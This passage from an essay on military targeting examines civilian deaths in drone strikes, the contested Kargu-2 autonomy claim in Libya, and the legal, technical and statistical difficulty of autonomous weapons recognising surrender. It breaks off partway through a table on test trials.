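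*Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, in Stars and Stripes, noted that the investigation recorded a sighting of two children among the vehicles before the strike, and that the operators "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians. Command posts in Afghanistan also failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were no threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. A letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McChrystal also approved training changes that included standard terminology for use under stress, which suggests that he thought the wording people used had contributed to the mistake.

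In this case the machine only supplied the picture, and people made every inference. Software that counted children and kept the count on the screen might have helped, since a crew would find that harder to ignore than a passing remark, but this crew already had the information. In *Compliance Trap*, Holder (2022) uses the incident to question the belief that civilians will be safe enough if armies follow the law. The criticism has some merit, because descriptions like "flanking" and "military-age male" make an attack look lawful, and here they were available before anybody had established who was in the vehicles.

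### Barisha, 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat was on his way home from work at an olive press, in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The shortest route to his village went through Barisha. American aircraft hit the van and then fired on the men as they fled. Both friends died. Barakat lost his right hand and badly injured his left, and surgeons later amputated part of his right arm.

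The public record contained nothing about artificial intelligence until 2026, when Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven came out. Maven is the Pentagon programme that runs image recognition over drone video and other data. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that most of the surveillance that night was aimed at al-Baghdadi's compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

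The software therefore flagged the target only in the sense that it detected a vehicle. People decided what the vehicle was doing there, and no public evidence shows that the software rated the van as hostile. This kind of software is good at finding things that people overlook, but a van that people overlooked was not necessarily hiding. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, mentions an earlier raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. More than half of Maven's detections were wrong in that early period, and Shabibi argues that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the software arrived there.

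The military says it destroyed the van because of how the van moved. Days after the raid, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". An internal assessment from June 2020 concluded that the men posed a threat because they had not heeded warning fire. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi* (2023) includes a redacted copy of the assessment, which has enough detail to check the claim.

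At 11:26 p.m. the van turned onto the road towards the compound, with American troops about 344 metres ahead. It drove 165 metres without receiving any warning. At 11:27 an aircraft fired across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, which kept going. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on the unlit road. The troops had earlier fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said he and his friends saw no such warning.

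The arithmetic for runners also applies to people who fail to stop after a warning shot. Most farm workers couldn't stop within two seconds of the shot, and a bomber would choose not to. If both groups almost always fail to stop, then failing to stop barely changes the odds that a person is a bomber. "Came toward us" isn't much better evidence, because anyone using that road to get home would also have come that way.

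After the first strike, the pilot believed he saw further explosions from the van, which could have meant it was carrying explosives. According to NPR, he then fired a rocket at the men as they ran. The Pentagon could not later establish what the explosions were. Civilians and fighters alike would run from a burning van, so the men's running gave almost no indication of which they were.

The military's best argument is that the base rate of hostile vehicles was high. American forces had engaged combatants at that intersection moments earlier, and a vehicle approaching a raid at night might well be carrying a bomb. That may have put the chance that the van was hostile as high as one in two, but the van's behaviour should not have changed that estimate. The troops would also have had some time to learn more. When the warning shots landed, the van was still about 180 metres away, which is roughly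 27 seconds of driving at 15 miles per hour. At a higher speed, the troops would have had less time to learn more, and the driver would have had less time to stop.

The Pentagon rejected the claim that the three men were civilians. US Central Command cleared its troops and classed the men as combatants, though NPR (2020) noted that the military had found no weapons. Officials first cited "initial reports" that the van had fired on helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that there had been no shooting from it. The analyst who summarised the case recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were fighters. In 2023 Central Command said it could find no record of one. Investigators apparently never spoke to Barakat. An advocacy group has receipts showing that he was taking olives to be pressed in the days before the strike.

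NPR (2024) later reported that the Pentagon had acknowledged a formal new investigation. According to Shabibi, the military never released the results. The official position therefore remains that these were combatants, but the public evidence strongly suggests they were not. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, called it misidentification.

### Libya, 2020

In spring 2020, forces of Libya's internationally recognised government broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) states that supply convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" from the air. News outlets around the world took this as the first known case of a machine hunting people by itself.

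The panel wrote that the attackers were armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to strike. This wording doesn't specify which weapon hit which convoy. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself using image recognition.

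The panel also wrote that the autonomous systems were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to their operator. This claim about their programming doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 in this mode selected and struck a particular person. The panel gave no place, date or victim for such a strike, and its annex on the weapon is only an infographic.

This passage does not tie any deaths to the Kargu-2 either. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, although The Verge, in an article that Rešlová reprints, took it to refer to his forces. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) was more careful. It reported that it was unclear whether the attack had killed any soldiers, but added that the UN experts implied it probably had. Howitzers and rocket launchers were firing in the same offensive, so even a list of the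 dead would not show which weapon killed them.

The sourcing is thin. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* traced the claim to a single confidential source, but the panel's footnote citing that source follows a later sentence, about electronic jamming. A general note to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses, the panel's own work and social media commentary, without linking any of them to the Kargu-2. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports the maker's denial that the drone had attacked autonomously. The maker has an interest in denying it, and had advertised machine learning that could respond to targets including people.

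Zachary Kallenborn, one of two specialists who spoke to The Verge, thought the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. The other, Jack McDonald of King's College London, thought the drone could operate autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. McDonald's reading fits the text better. Kallenborn also pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not a person is flying it, so witnesses on the ground could not have told whether someone was.

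A machine may have chosen the target in this case, but the panel did not establish that one did, or that any mistake was made. Retreating fighters remain lawful targets, so an attack by a weapon that pursued and struck only them would not in itself have been unlawful. The danger is to anyone else who might have been in the column. The panel wrote that Haftar's units usually "retreated in disarray", and troops in disarray are likely to include wounded men and men trying to surrender. Supply convoys can have civilian drivers. It is not known whether any such people were there, or whether a weapon could have told them apart from lawful targets.

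### Pattern of life

Armies judge people by their movements over days or weeks as well as by a run of a few seconds, a practice they call pattern-of-life analysis when it covers the longer period. Analysts or software record where a man sleeps, whom he visits, which roads he takes and when, and infer from these habits whether he is a fighter. Shabibi lists this among the tasks that Project Maven set out to automate.

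Watching a person for a week is better than a glance if each day adds new information. But habits repeat, and clues with a common cause add little to one another. Suppose a man drives past an enemy base every day for a week, and the first trip doubles the odds that he is a fighter. With a base rate of 5 per cent, that raises the probability to 9.5 per cent. Software that treats all seven trips as independent clues calculates 87 per cent. If the base is on his way to work, the correct figure on the seventh day is still about 9.5 per cent.

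People make the same mistake without calculating anything. Once an analyst believes that a house belongs to fighters, each visitor looks like a fighter and then seems to confirm that belief. A 2021 New York Times investigation of the Pentagon's own records on civilian casualties described how the military mistook rescuers hurrying towards a bombed building for Islamic State fighters. In another case, men who appeared to be moving in formation on motorcycles, as if about to attack, were ordinary motorcyclists. A military spokesman told the newspaper that "even with the best technology in the world, mistakes do happen".

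The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how a mistaken judgment can build up within a single day. American operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He made stops that fitted the operators' theory and loaded containers that held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military at first cited a second explosion as evidence that the car held explosives, as it had at Barisha, and later admitted that it was wrong.

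Maven played no part in that strike. Kraus recounts that one member of its team later argued that the victims would have lived if the programme had put AI on drone video sooner. Software might have spotted the children in time, but it's harder to see how it would have corrected the main error, which was the belief that there was a bomb. The operators could already see the car, the stops and the containers, and a detector that labelled all of them correctly would not have changed that belief.

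Living under drones also changes how people behave. They may hurry indoors when they hear one, avoid standing in groups or take a different road home. A system trained on how people behaved before the drones came could log all of this as evasion. They are evading the drones, but people who have done nothing wrong have reason to do that too.

Long observation also protects civilians. It can show that a family lives in a house, or that a street empties at a certain hour, and commanders use it to decide when to hold off. But there is no point in watching a man if every possible routine would count against him. To give the observation a chance of clearing him, an analyst could write down beforehand what a civilian in his position would be expected to do, and then count the days on which he did it.

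### Attacks that were not mistakes

Drones also kill running civilians who have not been mistaken for fighters. In May 2025 the United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of attacking civilians during months of drone attacks in and around Kherson. Ukraine holds the city, and Russian forces are across the Dnipro river. Drone pilots watching live video had dropped explosives on people who were walking, cycling or driving, and had struck ambulances. In October 2025 the commission described similar attacks along a much longer stretch of the river, including drones that chased people over long distances as they tried to reach shelter.

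In these attacks, as in Uruzgan, people chose the targets and the machine only supplied the picture. But the Uruzgan commander believed he was attacking fighters, while the commission found that the pilots at Kherson knew their victims were civilians. Better recognition software would not have saved the Kherson victims, and such pilots could use it to find more civilians to attack. Kraus cites Russia's drone attacks on Ukrainian civilians as an example of the atrocities that AI might make easier.

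A video of one drone striking one running man may not show whether the killing was murder or a misreading, and an army accused of murder has a strong motive to call it a misreading. The commission could reach a conclusion about intent because it examined a long series of attacks. Although misreading might explain a strike on a man running with a long object in his hands, it is a poor explanation for months of strikes on cyclists, pedestrians and ambulances by pilots who could see them clearly.

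## Recognising a person who surrenders

A fighter who wants to surrender has to make his enemy notice, and where drones arrive before soldiers, he may first have to signal to a camera. His status changes when he surrenders, and a system may have only seconds to register the signal. Surrender should still be easier to recognise than fleeing, because it is a deliberate signal meant to be understood.

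### What a surrendering fighter intends

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, made the fullest case for doubting that machines can recognise surrender. He saw no reason in principle why they couldn't, since people can, but he expected it to stay difficult for perhaps several decades, partly because of perception and partly because of context.

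Sparrow grants that a weapon may become good at finding soldiers. It could, for instance, classify every body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm as a soldier. A man who has just laid his rifle at his feet still fits that rule. To spare him, the weapon has to recognise that he has dropped the rifle, left cover and put his hands up, which is harder than detecting him. Software has become much better at recognising actions since 2015. That weakens Sparrow's argument about perception when the camera has a close, level, unobstructed view, but much less when a drone is looking steeply down, where the models tested on drone video lost about half their accuracy or more.

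Signals of surrender differ from one kind of unit to another, and programmers have no complete list that everybody accepts. A tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out onto or beside the tank. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while the crew comes on deck, or its captain announces the surrender by underwater telephone. According to Sparrow, aircraft have no widely agreed signal, but Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues from the official commentary to the Protocol that a pilot can surrender by waggling his wings.

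Two armies may also follow different conventions, so Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender comes down to recognising what someone intends. He finds three intentions in it:

1. The fighter means to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control.
2. He means the enemy to perceive this.
3. He means to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable.

A man who slides his rifle into a ditch and lies low meets only the first condition. If he also waves a hand from a dark doorway, he meets the second but not the third, because his enemy could still reasonably miss him. Sparrow includes the third condition because surrender works like a promise. Saying "I promise" makes the promise, and in the same way a fighter surrenders by sincerely showing that he is giving up, after which his enemy may no longer attack him.

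### A signal that costs nothing

Some fighters raise their hands without intending to surrender. Sparrow argues that a weapon unable to detect this would be easy to deceive, because its targets could signal surrender whenever it threatened them and resume fighting once it had moved on.

Suppose a drone never fires on anyone with raised hands, and it finds 100 fighters in a wood, ten of whom want to surrender. At first only those ten raise their hands. The other 90 see that this works, and they lose nothing by doing the same, since the drone can't take prisoners and they can pick up their rifles when it leaves. Before long all 100 raise their hands under every drone. The chance that a man with raised hands wants to surrender is then only 10 per cent, the same as an observer would have estimated before he raised them.

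An army that notices this will want its weapons to discount the gesture. But a weapon that fires anyway kills the ten sincere men along with the 90 others. Once other soldiers learn of this, those who want to surrender have no reason to raise their hands, so they fight on. More of the attacker's soldiers then die in fighting that accepting surrender would have prevented.

A compromise would be to spare each group once and attack if its surrender proves to be a trick. Sparrow thinks software could plausibly recognise the trick if a unit opened fire just after the drone broke off its attack. It would be harder to judge the same unit raising its hands again, because before firing the weapon would have to establish that both signals were deliberate deceptions. The men who fired may not have been the men who signalled, as seems to have happened at Goose Green, and a tracker that swaps people's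 identities when their paths cross could not reliably show who did which.

Sparrow thinks a man who sincerely surrenders to a drone is entitled to fight again if nobody comes to collect him within a reasonable time. He fears that armies would then come to suspect every surrender to a machine, which he calls disastrous. Sparrow also describes a feigned surrender to a weapon as illegal, but Article 37 covers killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by such a trick. A man who fakes surrender only to destroy an unmanned drone has arguably done none of these, so the article may not cover him.

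Faking surrender works because a fighter can raise his hands without giving anything up. If he must also leave his rifle behind, walk 200 metres across open ground and enter custody, he loses the weapon and the freedom that a faker hopes to keep but a sincere man has already decided to give up. Soldiers can require this by ordering prisoners to come forward. A weapon that can only strike or fly on can't do so by itself.

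### Clear expression and mind-reading

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks that critics demand far more of machines than the law does. Article 41 requires a clear expression of surrender, so the attacker doesn't have to infer hidden intentions. A person can express this by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, showing a white flag or saying that they surrender. These recognised gestures also involve, or come with, acts that remove the person's ability to do harm. Someone who shouts "I surrender" but keeps firing is not protected. On this view, software could recognise patterns such as dropping a weapon and raising the hands.

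Wood is right about the law, so there is much less need to work out whether a person who signals surrender means it. A weapon that spared everyone who made the standard signs would not break Article 41 by doing so, even if half of them were lying. False surrenders are a military problem, but they bear on the law indirectly by giving armies a motive to build weapons that spare fewer people than Article 41 requires.

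His claim about the technology is less well supported. A soldier can express surrender clearly only to a recipient able to recognise it, and the ICRC's comparison of a soldier laying down his weapon with one preparing to shoulder it shows how hard that can be. Both soldiers may be bent at the waist with a rifle held away from the body, and a single frame from the middle of either movement could belong to the other. The movements differ in the order of their frames and in where the rifle ends up, on the ground or against a shoulder.

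Software could probably tell a man who is surrendering from one who is about to shoot if it waited for the end of his movement and had enough pixels. An army willing to lose a drone can make it wait another second, but if the drone is protecting a squad, a man who is about to shoot could kill soldiers during the delay.

The ICRC infers that only humans can reliably assess the context of such an act. The example doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it shows only what a few sensor readings leave out, and a general vision-language model with a good view would have much more information. The ICRC's narrower argument, that a stored target profile is unlikely to allow for every signal that a person is protected, is hard to fault.

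Even the standard gestures of surrender are not recognised everywhere. Wood lists the white flag as a recognised way to surrender, but American, Canadian and some other manuals don't give it that meaning. He also imagines an autonomous drone that mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The same drone might well classify a white cloth tied to a stick as a long weapon, so a man who raised one to surrender would appear to be armed.

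### Wounded, armed or half hidden

A soldier with an injured arm may be unable to raise both hands. According to the ICRC, a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of unbearable pain, or move towards the enemy's line to surrender and get medical care. Without context, moving towards the enemy's line looks like an advance. An unconscious soldier is protected because of his condition, so he doesn't need to signal surrender.

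Wood points out that wounds alone don't protect a fighter, and someone who goes on shooting after losing a leg remains a lawful target. He also thinks the duty to recognise who is protected varies with what the attacker can find out. He relies on the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried after the Second World War, under which courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him when he acted. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and look at him before firing, but a pilot strafing the same trench from a fast jet can't and isn't legally required to. For an autonomous weapon, the duty would depend on its distance from the person and on its sensors.

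Taken alone, this would mean that the worse an army's sensors are, the fewer people it must spare. Wood answers that the weapon's limits restrict where commanders may use it, and he accepts in a note that a weapon certain to kill every enemy fighter would violate the ban on denying quarter. All autonomous weapons will therefore arguably need at least a minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless the army uses them in a way that makes this unnecessary, such as for single strikes that can't hit people already wounded. This puts him closer to the ICRC than the tone of his article suggests. The comparison with the pilot is also imperfect, because a pilot who glimpses raised arms can break off the attack, but a weapon with no category for raised arms can't recognise them however clearly its sensors detect them.

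Weapons, like wounds, are an unreliable guide to whether a person is out of the fight. A man may surrender with a rifle slung across his back because he is afraid to reach for the strap. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that even armed, healthy soldiers who have not offered to surrender can be out of the fight. In their example, a tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War meets an Iraqi platoon in empty desert. The Iraqis have rifles but apparently no radio, so they can neither damage the tanks nor call for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that the platoon is therefore in the brigade's power and out of the fight. If the brigade has foot soldiers walking beside the tanks, the platoon can kill some of them and becomes a lawful target again.

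They apply this to an autonomous Reaper drone that passes over a company of enemy soldiers in the hills. The drone should arguably not attack them if it is alone, but it may if it is protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground. The image of the enemy is the same in both cases, so the software would have to take account of where its own side's troops are and what the enemy could do to them.

Few armies would accept this reading of the law. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct response to the objection that it seems to protect troops on a supply train far from the front, whom everyone agrees an enemy may bomb. Wood has since called it arguably incorrect to treat an enemy as defenceless before he is captured or incapacitated. Their argument still supports a more modest point, that being armed, unarmed or wounded rarely settles by itself whether a man is out of the fight. They also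 conclude that commanders must be able to change quickly how a weapon classifies people, because control of a city can shift district by district, sometimes daily.

Distance and cover are harder problems because the image lacks the information needed to recognise a surrender. In a frame that covers 200 metres of street, a bare hand held out of a dugout is less than two pixels long and less than one wide. Perhaps the man in the dugout hasn't clearly expressed an intention to surrender to that camera, so by the letter of the rule it may be lawful to attack him. A soldier who was unsure would shout at him to come out, but a weapon that can only strike or leave cannot do that.

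### The South Korean sentry gun

According to several accounts, the SGR-A1 can speak to an intruder. It is a fixed sentry gun that a team led by Samsung Techwin developed for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and writers on both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons cite it. Velez-Green (*The South Korean Sentry*, 2015) states that it can detect people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night, issue spoken warnings, and recognise a surrender if, for example, the intruder drops his weapon and raises his hands. If he doesn't surrender, it can fire a machine gun at a range of up to 800 metres.

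The essay describes no test of the surrender function and gives no error rate. Wood cites it and a BBC article when he writes that existing autonomous platforms include this kind of recognition, but in his endnote he reports only that certain South Korean systems "are claimed" to have it.

A caption published by Human Rights Watch (2012) describes a 2007 photograph of the robot during a test with "a surrendering enemy soldier". According to the caption, the robot fires if a human grants the command. The photograph can't show whether software labelled the man's gesture or an operator saw it on a screen, and the equipment would have served either purpose. Samsung Techwin's product sheet, *Samsung SGR Series*, advertises low-light and thermal cameras and a separate tracking unit that follows one target while the surveillance unit searches for others.

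Accounts also conflict over whether the gun can fire by itself. Velez-Green thinks it can, with a nearby operator able to stop it. He bases this partly on a 2007 remark by the leader of the Samsung team that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting, which he takes to imply that the robot could make it. That one word is weak evidence, but he also cites a study for the US Office of Naval Research and several news reports. In 2010 a company spokesman denied that the robots could fire automatically. Army Technology, reporting on a trial at a guard post, describes a robot that alerts a command centre and can open fire when ordered to.

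StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reported that in an early trial of sensors and armed robots on the border, which ended in late 2007 after a year, the sensors failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. The site is not a strong source, and the equipment may have improved before the later trial. Failing to detect people who are hiding is also different from missing a raised hand, because someone who wants to surrender will try to be seen.

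According to Velez-Green, the engineers programmed the gun to treat every human in the zone as an enemy. He considers this reasonable because civilians are kept out, though he concedes that robotic sensors of the time could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants. But some people cross that border to surrender. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier got over the fences unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. The gun would have correctly classed him as an enemy, and his safety would then have depended on its surrender function, which nobody has publicly tested.

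### Surrenders to machines with people behind them

Soldiers have surrendered to drones since at least 1991. During the Gulf War, the battleship USS Wisconsin used a small unarmed drone, the Pioneer, to find targets for its guns on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait. Iraqi soldiers there had learned that shells followed the sound of the drone. When it came back, they waved white cloths at it. The operators watching the video recognised this as a surrender and asked their captain what to do.

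Ukraine now has a procedure for surrendering to a drone. The government opened a surrender hotline called I Want to Live in September 2022, and in December that year the army published a video explaining to Russian soldiers how to surrender this way. Broadly, the soldier arranges the surrender in advance if he can, puts down his weapon and shows the drone his empty hands. The pilot moves the drone to show that he has understood, then flies it slowly towards Ukrainian positions while the soldier follows. If the drone's battery runs low, the soldier waits for another. Ukrainian troops then search him and take him prisoner.

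Much of this is credible evidence of surrender, which the drone over the wood lacked. Someone who means to go on fighting has little reason to follow a drone across open ground, without a rifle, towards waiting soldiers.

Soldiers cannot always arrange their surrender beforehand. In May 2023 a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, was alone in a trench near Bakhmut while Ukrainian drones attacked it. He looked up and pleaded with gestures. The pilots and their commanders, watching on screens, decided to spare him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He followed it and reached Ukrainian lines alive, although Russian forces fired in his direction on the way.

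The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade reported capturing Russian soldiers in July 2025 without using infantry in the assault. Its drones and explosive-laden ground robots attacked a fortified position in the Kharkiv region. After one robot exploded, and as another approached, the soldiers inside held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. A drone then led them to the brigade's lines. Footage from January 2026 appears to show three more Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground robot armed with a machine gun.

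People controlled the machines remotely in all of these cases, so the cases don't show that an autonomous weapon can accept a surrender. The operators recognised Anitin's pleading and the cardboard sign as surrender, even though neither was in any manual. A small classifier trained on raised hands would have had no category for either, but a general vision-language model could probably read the sign. The pilots' side also had to hold its fire, answer Anitin, choose a route and have troops ready at the end of it, which required the cooperation of people far from the camera.

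These stories also come mostly from the units that took the prisoners. Units have a strong incentive to publicise the surrenders they accept and to conceal cases where their drone killed a man with his hands up, so the known cases can't be used to calculate a success rate.

### The Apache crew and the lawyer

Better sensors wouldn't have saved the two men whom the American Apache crew killed in Iraq in February 2007, because the crew attacked on a lawyer's advice that nobody could surrender to an aircraft. According to the leaked log, after the crew received that advice, the men got back into their truck and drove away. A missile missed them, they ran into a shack, and the crew killed them there. Their flight is a weak argument that they had lost the protection of Article 41, which ends when a person tries to escape. Nobody had accepted their surrender or told them what to do, and men under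 missile fire will run whether or not they meant to give up.

The lawyer's reasoning would apply even more strongly to an autonomous drone, which can't guard a prisoner or lead him anywhere unless someone has built it to. Sparrow rejects the view that a person can surrender only to a unit able to take control of him, which would mean that a weapon that can't take prisoners needn't recognise surrender. He argues that even if this view were correct, it would make such weapons unethical in many roles, because the people facing them would have no way to give up. Practice also counts against the lawyer. Sailors in 1991 understood an offer of surrender made to a drone, and Ukrainian pilots have since guided prisoners in from the air. The helicopter crew could have kept watch and called for a patrol. This might have failed, but it was a practical option, which the lawyer assumed they didn't have.

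### Beacons, emblems and spoken orders

If machines are bad at recognising gestures, armies could give people a device that sends a signal machines recognise well. Sparrow examines one such device, a surrender beacon, which would transmit an internationally agreed signal and frequency. He finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, where it would also help human enemies recognise a surrender. Equipping every infantry unit, let alone every soldier, is much less likely, and he thinks it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents could supply their members with one.

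The rules for using a surrender beacon would matter more than the device itself. If raised hands still counted as surrender, the weapon would still have to recognise them, and the beacon would only be an additional signal. If the beacon were the only valid signal, a soldier who had lost it or whose battery was dead could not surrender to a machine. Sparrow considers it debatable whether such a policy would be acceptable, since no system can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds. Under Article 41 as it stands, however, a state could hardly remove protection from a person with raised hands by announcing that it would accept only radio signals.

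Beacons would also be easy to abuse. A crew could leave one running on a rocket launcher, for example. Jamming, which is routine in Ukraine, could drown out the signal. If one man in a trench of ten switches on a beacon that is accurate only to within five metres, the attacker won't know which of the ten is surrendering. The man's own officers could also detect the transmission, and a soldier who starts towards the enemy may be in danger from his own side, as Anitin's walk shows. Many commanders would presumably confiscate the devices.

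A printed emblem is cheaper. Soldiers could, for example, hold up a cloth with a pattern of black and white squares, eight squares across. If software needs at least two pixels for each square, the cloth would have to be about 42 centimetres wide to be readable in the frame that covers 50 metres, and 1.7 metres wide in the frame that covers 200 metres. The soldier would also have to hold it flat and facing the camera. Ordinary ink may not show up on a thermal camera, so a cloth for use at night would need materials that give off different amounts of heat.

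The side that uses the weapons could supply the cloths. In 1991 American aircraft dropped millions of leaflets on Iraqi positions with instructions for surrendering, and many soldiers came forward holding them. Supplying cloths this way would solve part of the supply problem, including for insurgents, but it would not prevent faking. Anyone can pick up a leaflet, and if a cloth alone stops an attack, people can fake surrender with it as easily as with empty hands. Sparrow thinks beacons would be more useful on hospital ships and perhaps on other protected sites. A hospital stays in one place, and an attacker can check from other sources that it is a hospital.

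Giving spoken orders comes closest to what a soldier does. A loudspeaker can tell someone to drop his weapon and come forward, and his response is better evidence than his posture was. A sentry gun or a hovering drone could wait for that response, but a diving drone may not have time. It may cover 150 metres in six seconds, while the exchange would take seven if the order lasted three seconds, the person took two to obey, and the weapon needed two more to recognise the result and turn away.

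The man also has to hear the order over gunfire and understand the language. If he doesn't, he will seem to have refused, like the driver at Barisha who kept going after a warning shot he may not have understood. Some who fail to obey will be civilians, who have nothing to surrender and may not realise the order is meant for them.

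## How reliable recognition must be, and how to test it

No way of signalling surrender works every time, and soldiers miss surrenders too. Whoever approves a weapon therefore has to decide how often it may miss a surrender, and then measure how often it does.

### Three standards

Sparrow describes three levels at which a machine might count as reliable at recognising surrender:

1. It does as well as actual soldiers in the field, including those who are careless or never bother to look.
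2. It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered before they attack.
3. It is perfect, or very nearly.

Someone who judges actions by their consequences should accept the first standard, because if soldiers miss eight surrenders in 100 and a machine misses seven, the machine saves a life. But anyone who thinks, with Kant, that a surrendering man has a right not to be attacked should want at least the second standard, since otherwise the army would owe him less just because it sent a robot.

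Sparrow finds the case for requiring perfection more contentious but still arguable. People may forgive a soldier who did his best and still shot a man who had surrendered, but the soldier has still broken the rule never to attack such a man. Human eyesight and attention limit what anyone can demand of a soldier, and machines have no obvious limit of that kind. Sparrow doesn't choose among the three standards.

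The second standard is closest to the law, since Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight. Perfect recognition is a sensible aim, but requiring it would rule out almost every weapon, with or without software.

### When to fire

Recognition software never returns certainty, so someone must set the confidence at which the weapon may fire. Suppose that killing a protected person is 19 times as bad as sparing a fighter, and let p be the probability that the person in view is a lawful target. Firing has an expected cost of 19 × (1 − p), and holding fire has an expected cost of p. Firing is the lesser evil only if

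p > 19 × (1 − p), that is, p > 19/20, or 95 per cent.

If a civilian's death is k times as bad as a fighter's escape, the threshold for shooting is a k/(k + 1) probability that the person is a fighter, so a ratio of 99 to 1 gives 99 per cent. The formula can also be used to find the ratio implied by a decision to shoot. In the quiet street where a runner had a 17 per cent chance of being a fighter, a soldier who shot him would be treating a civilian's death as about a fifth as bad as a fighter's escape.

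No treaty specifies the ratio, and no single ratio suits every case. Sparing a man who is about to throw a grenade into a crowded trench does far more harm than sparing one who is walking away, so the threshold should be stricter for a drone that has nobody to protect. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more video, which may be the better choice even at 96 per cent. Someone who thinks rights can't be traded at any rate will reject the ratio, but still needs a threshold unless they would forbid every shot that involves any doubt.

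### When 95 per cent means 50

A confidence threshold of 95 per cent works as intended only if the software is right 95 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence. Engineers call such software *calibrated*, and a lot of software isn't. A classifier's scores add up to one by design, even if they don't match how often it is right. Training pushes the correct answer's score towards one on familiar examples, which often leaves the model overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

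The mix of people in the training data can do even more damage. Suppose half of them were fighters, and the model gives a man in the street a 95 per cent chance of being a fighter, or odds of 19 to 1. The odds in the training data were even, so the image alone multiplied them by 19. In a town where one person in 20 is a fighter, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same image raises them only to even. The man is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter, but the screen still shows 95 per cent. Engineers can correct for this if they know the local share of fighters, but armies seldom know it, and it changes from one district to the next.

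Testers can check the software's calibration by counting how many people with a given rating turn out to be protected. Of 400 people rated about 95 per cent likely to be lawful targets, around 20 should be protected. If 60 are, the real figure is 85 per cent. Testers would have to repeat the count wherever the army plans to use the weapon.

### Small error rates and large wars

Suppose an army's autonomous weapons engage 10,000 people, 2 per cent of whom try to surrender. If the software misses 5 per cent of those 200 attempts, the weapons kill ten people who were trying to surrender.

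An overall accuracy score would hide missed surrenders. If one person tried to surrender in each of 200 engagements out of 10,000, a weapon that ignored every surrender would kill all 200 people and still be right in 98 per cent of engagements. Testers therefore need to separately report the miss rate, which is the share of real surrenders that the software fails to recognise.

False alarms also matter, because they create pressure to accept a higher miss rate. If the software wrongly classifies 5 per cent of the other 9,800 people as surrendering, it spares 490 fighters who never gave up. It would hold fire 680 times, and only 190 of those cases, or 28 per cent, would be real surrenders. Commanders would notice that most of the fighters their weapons spared had gone on fighting, and would ask for software that requires stronger evidence of surrender, which would miss more real surrenders.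 An army that means to keep the miss rate low should set a maximum miss rate before that happens.

Software also repeats its errors. Soldiers who each miss one surrender in 20 tend to miss different ones, but every copy of a program misses the same kinds. If the missed 5 per cent are all people who kneel instead of standing, kneeling will be fatal wherever the program is used until someone changes it. A correction reaches every copy, whereas retraining an army does not reliably correct every soldier.

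### How many trials are enough

A weapon that fails to recognise 1 per cent of surrenders has a 99 per cent chance of passing any one trial, and a chance of 0.99ⁿ of passing n independent trials in a row. That chance falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. About 300 trials without a failure therefore support a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which means that a weapon with a higher miss rate would pass them all less than one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of trials completed without a failure gives roughly the upper limit on the miss rate at that confidence level.

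| Trials without a failure | Miss rate supported | Deaths at that rate, per 10,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | below 5% | 10 |
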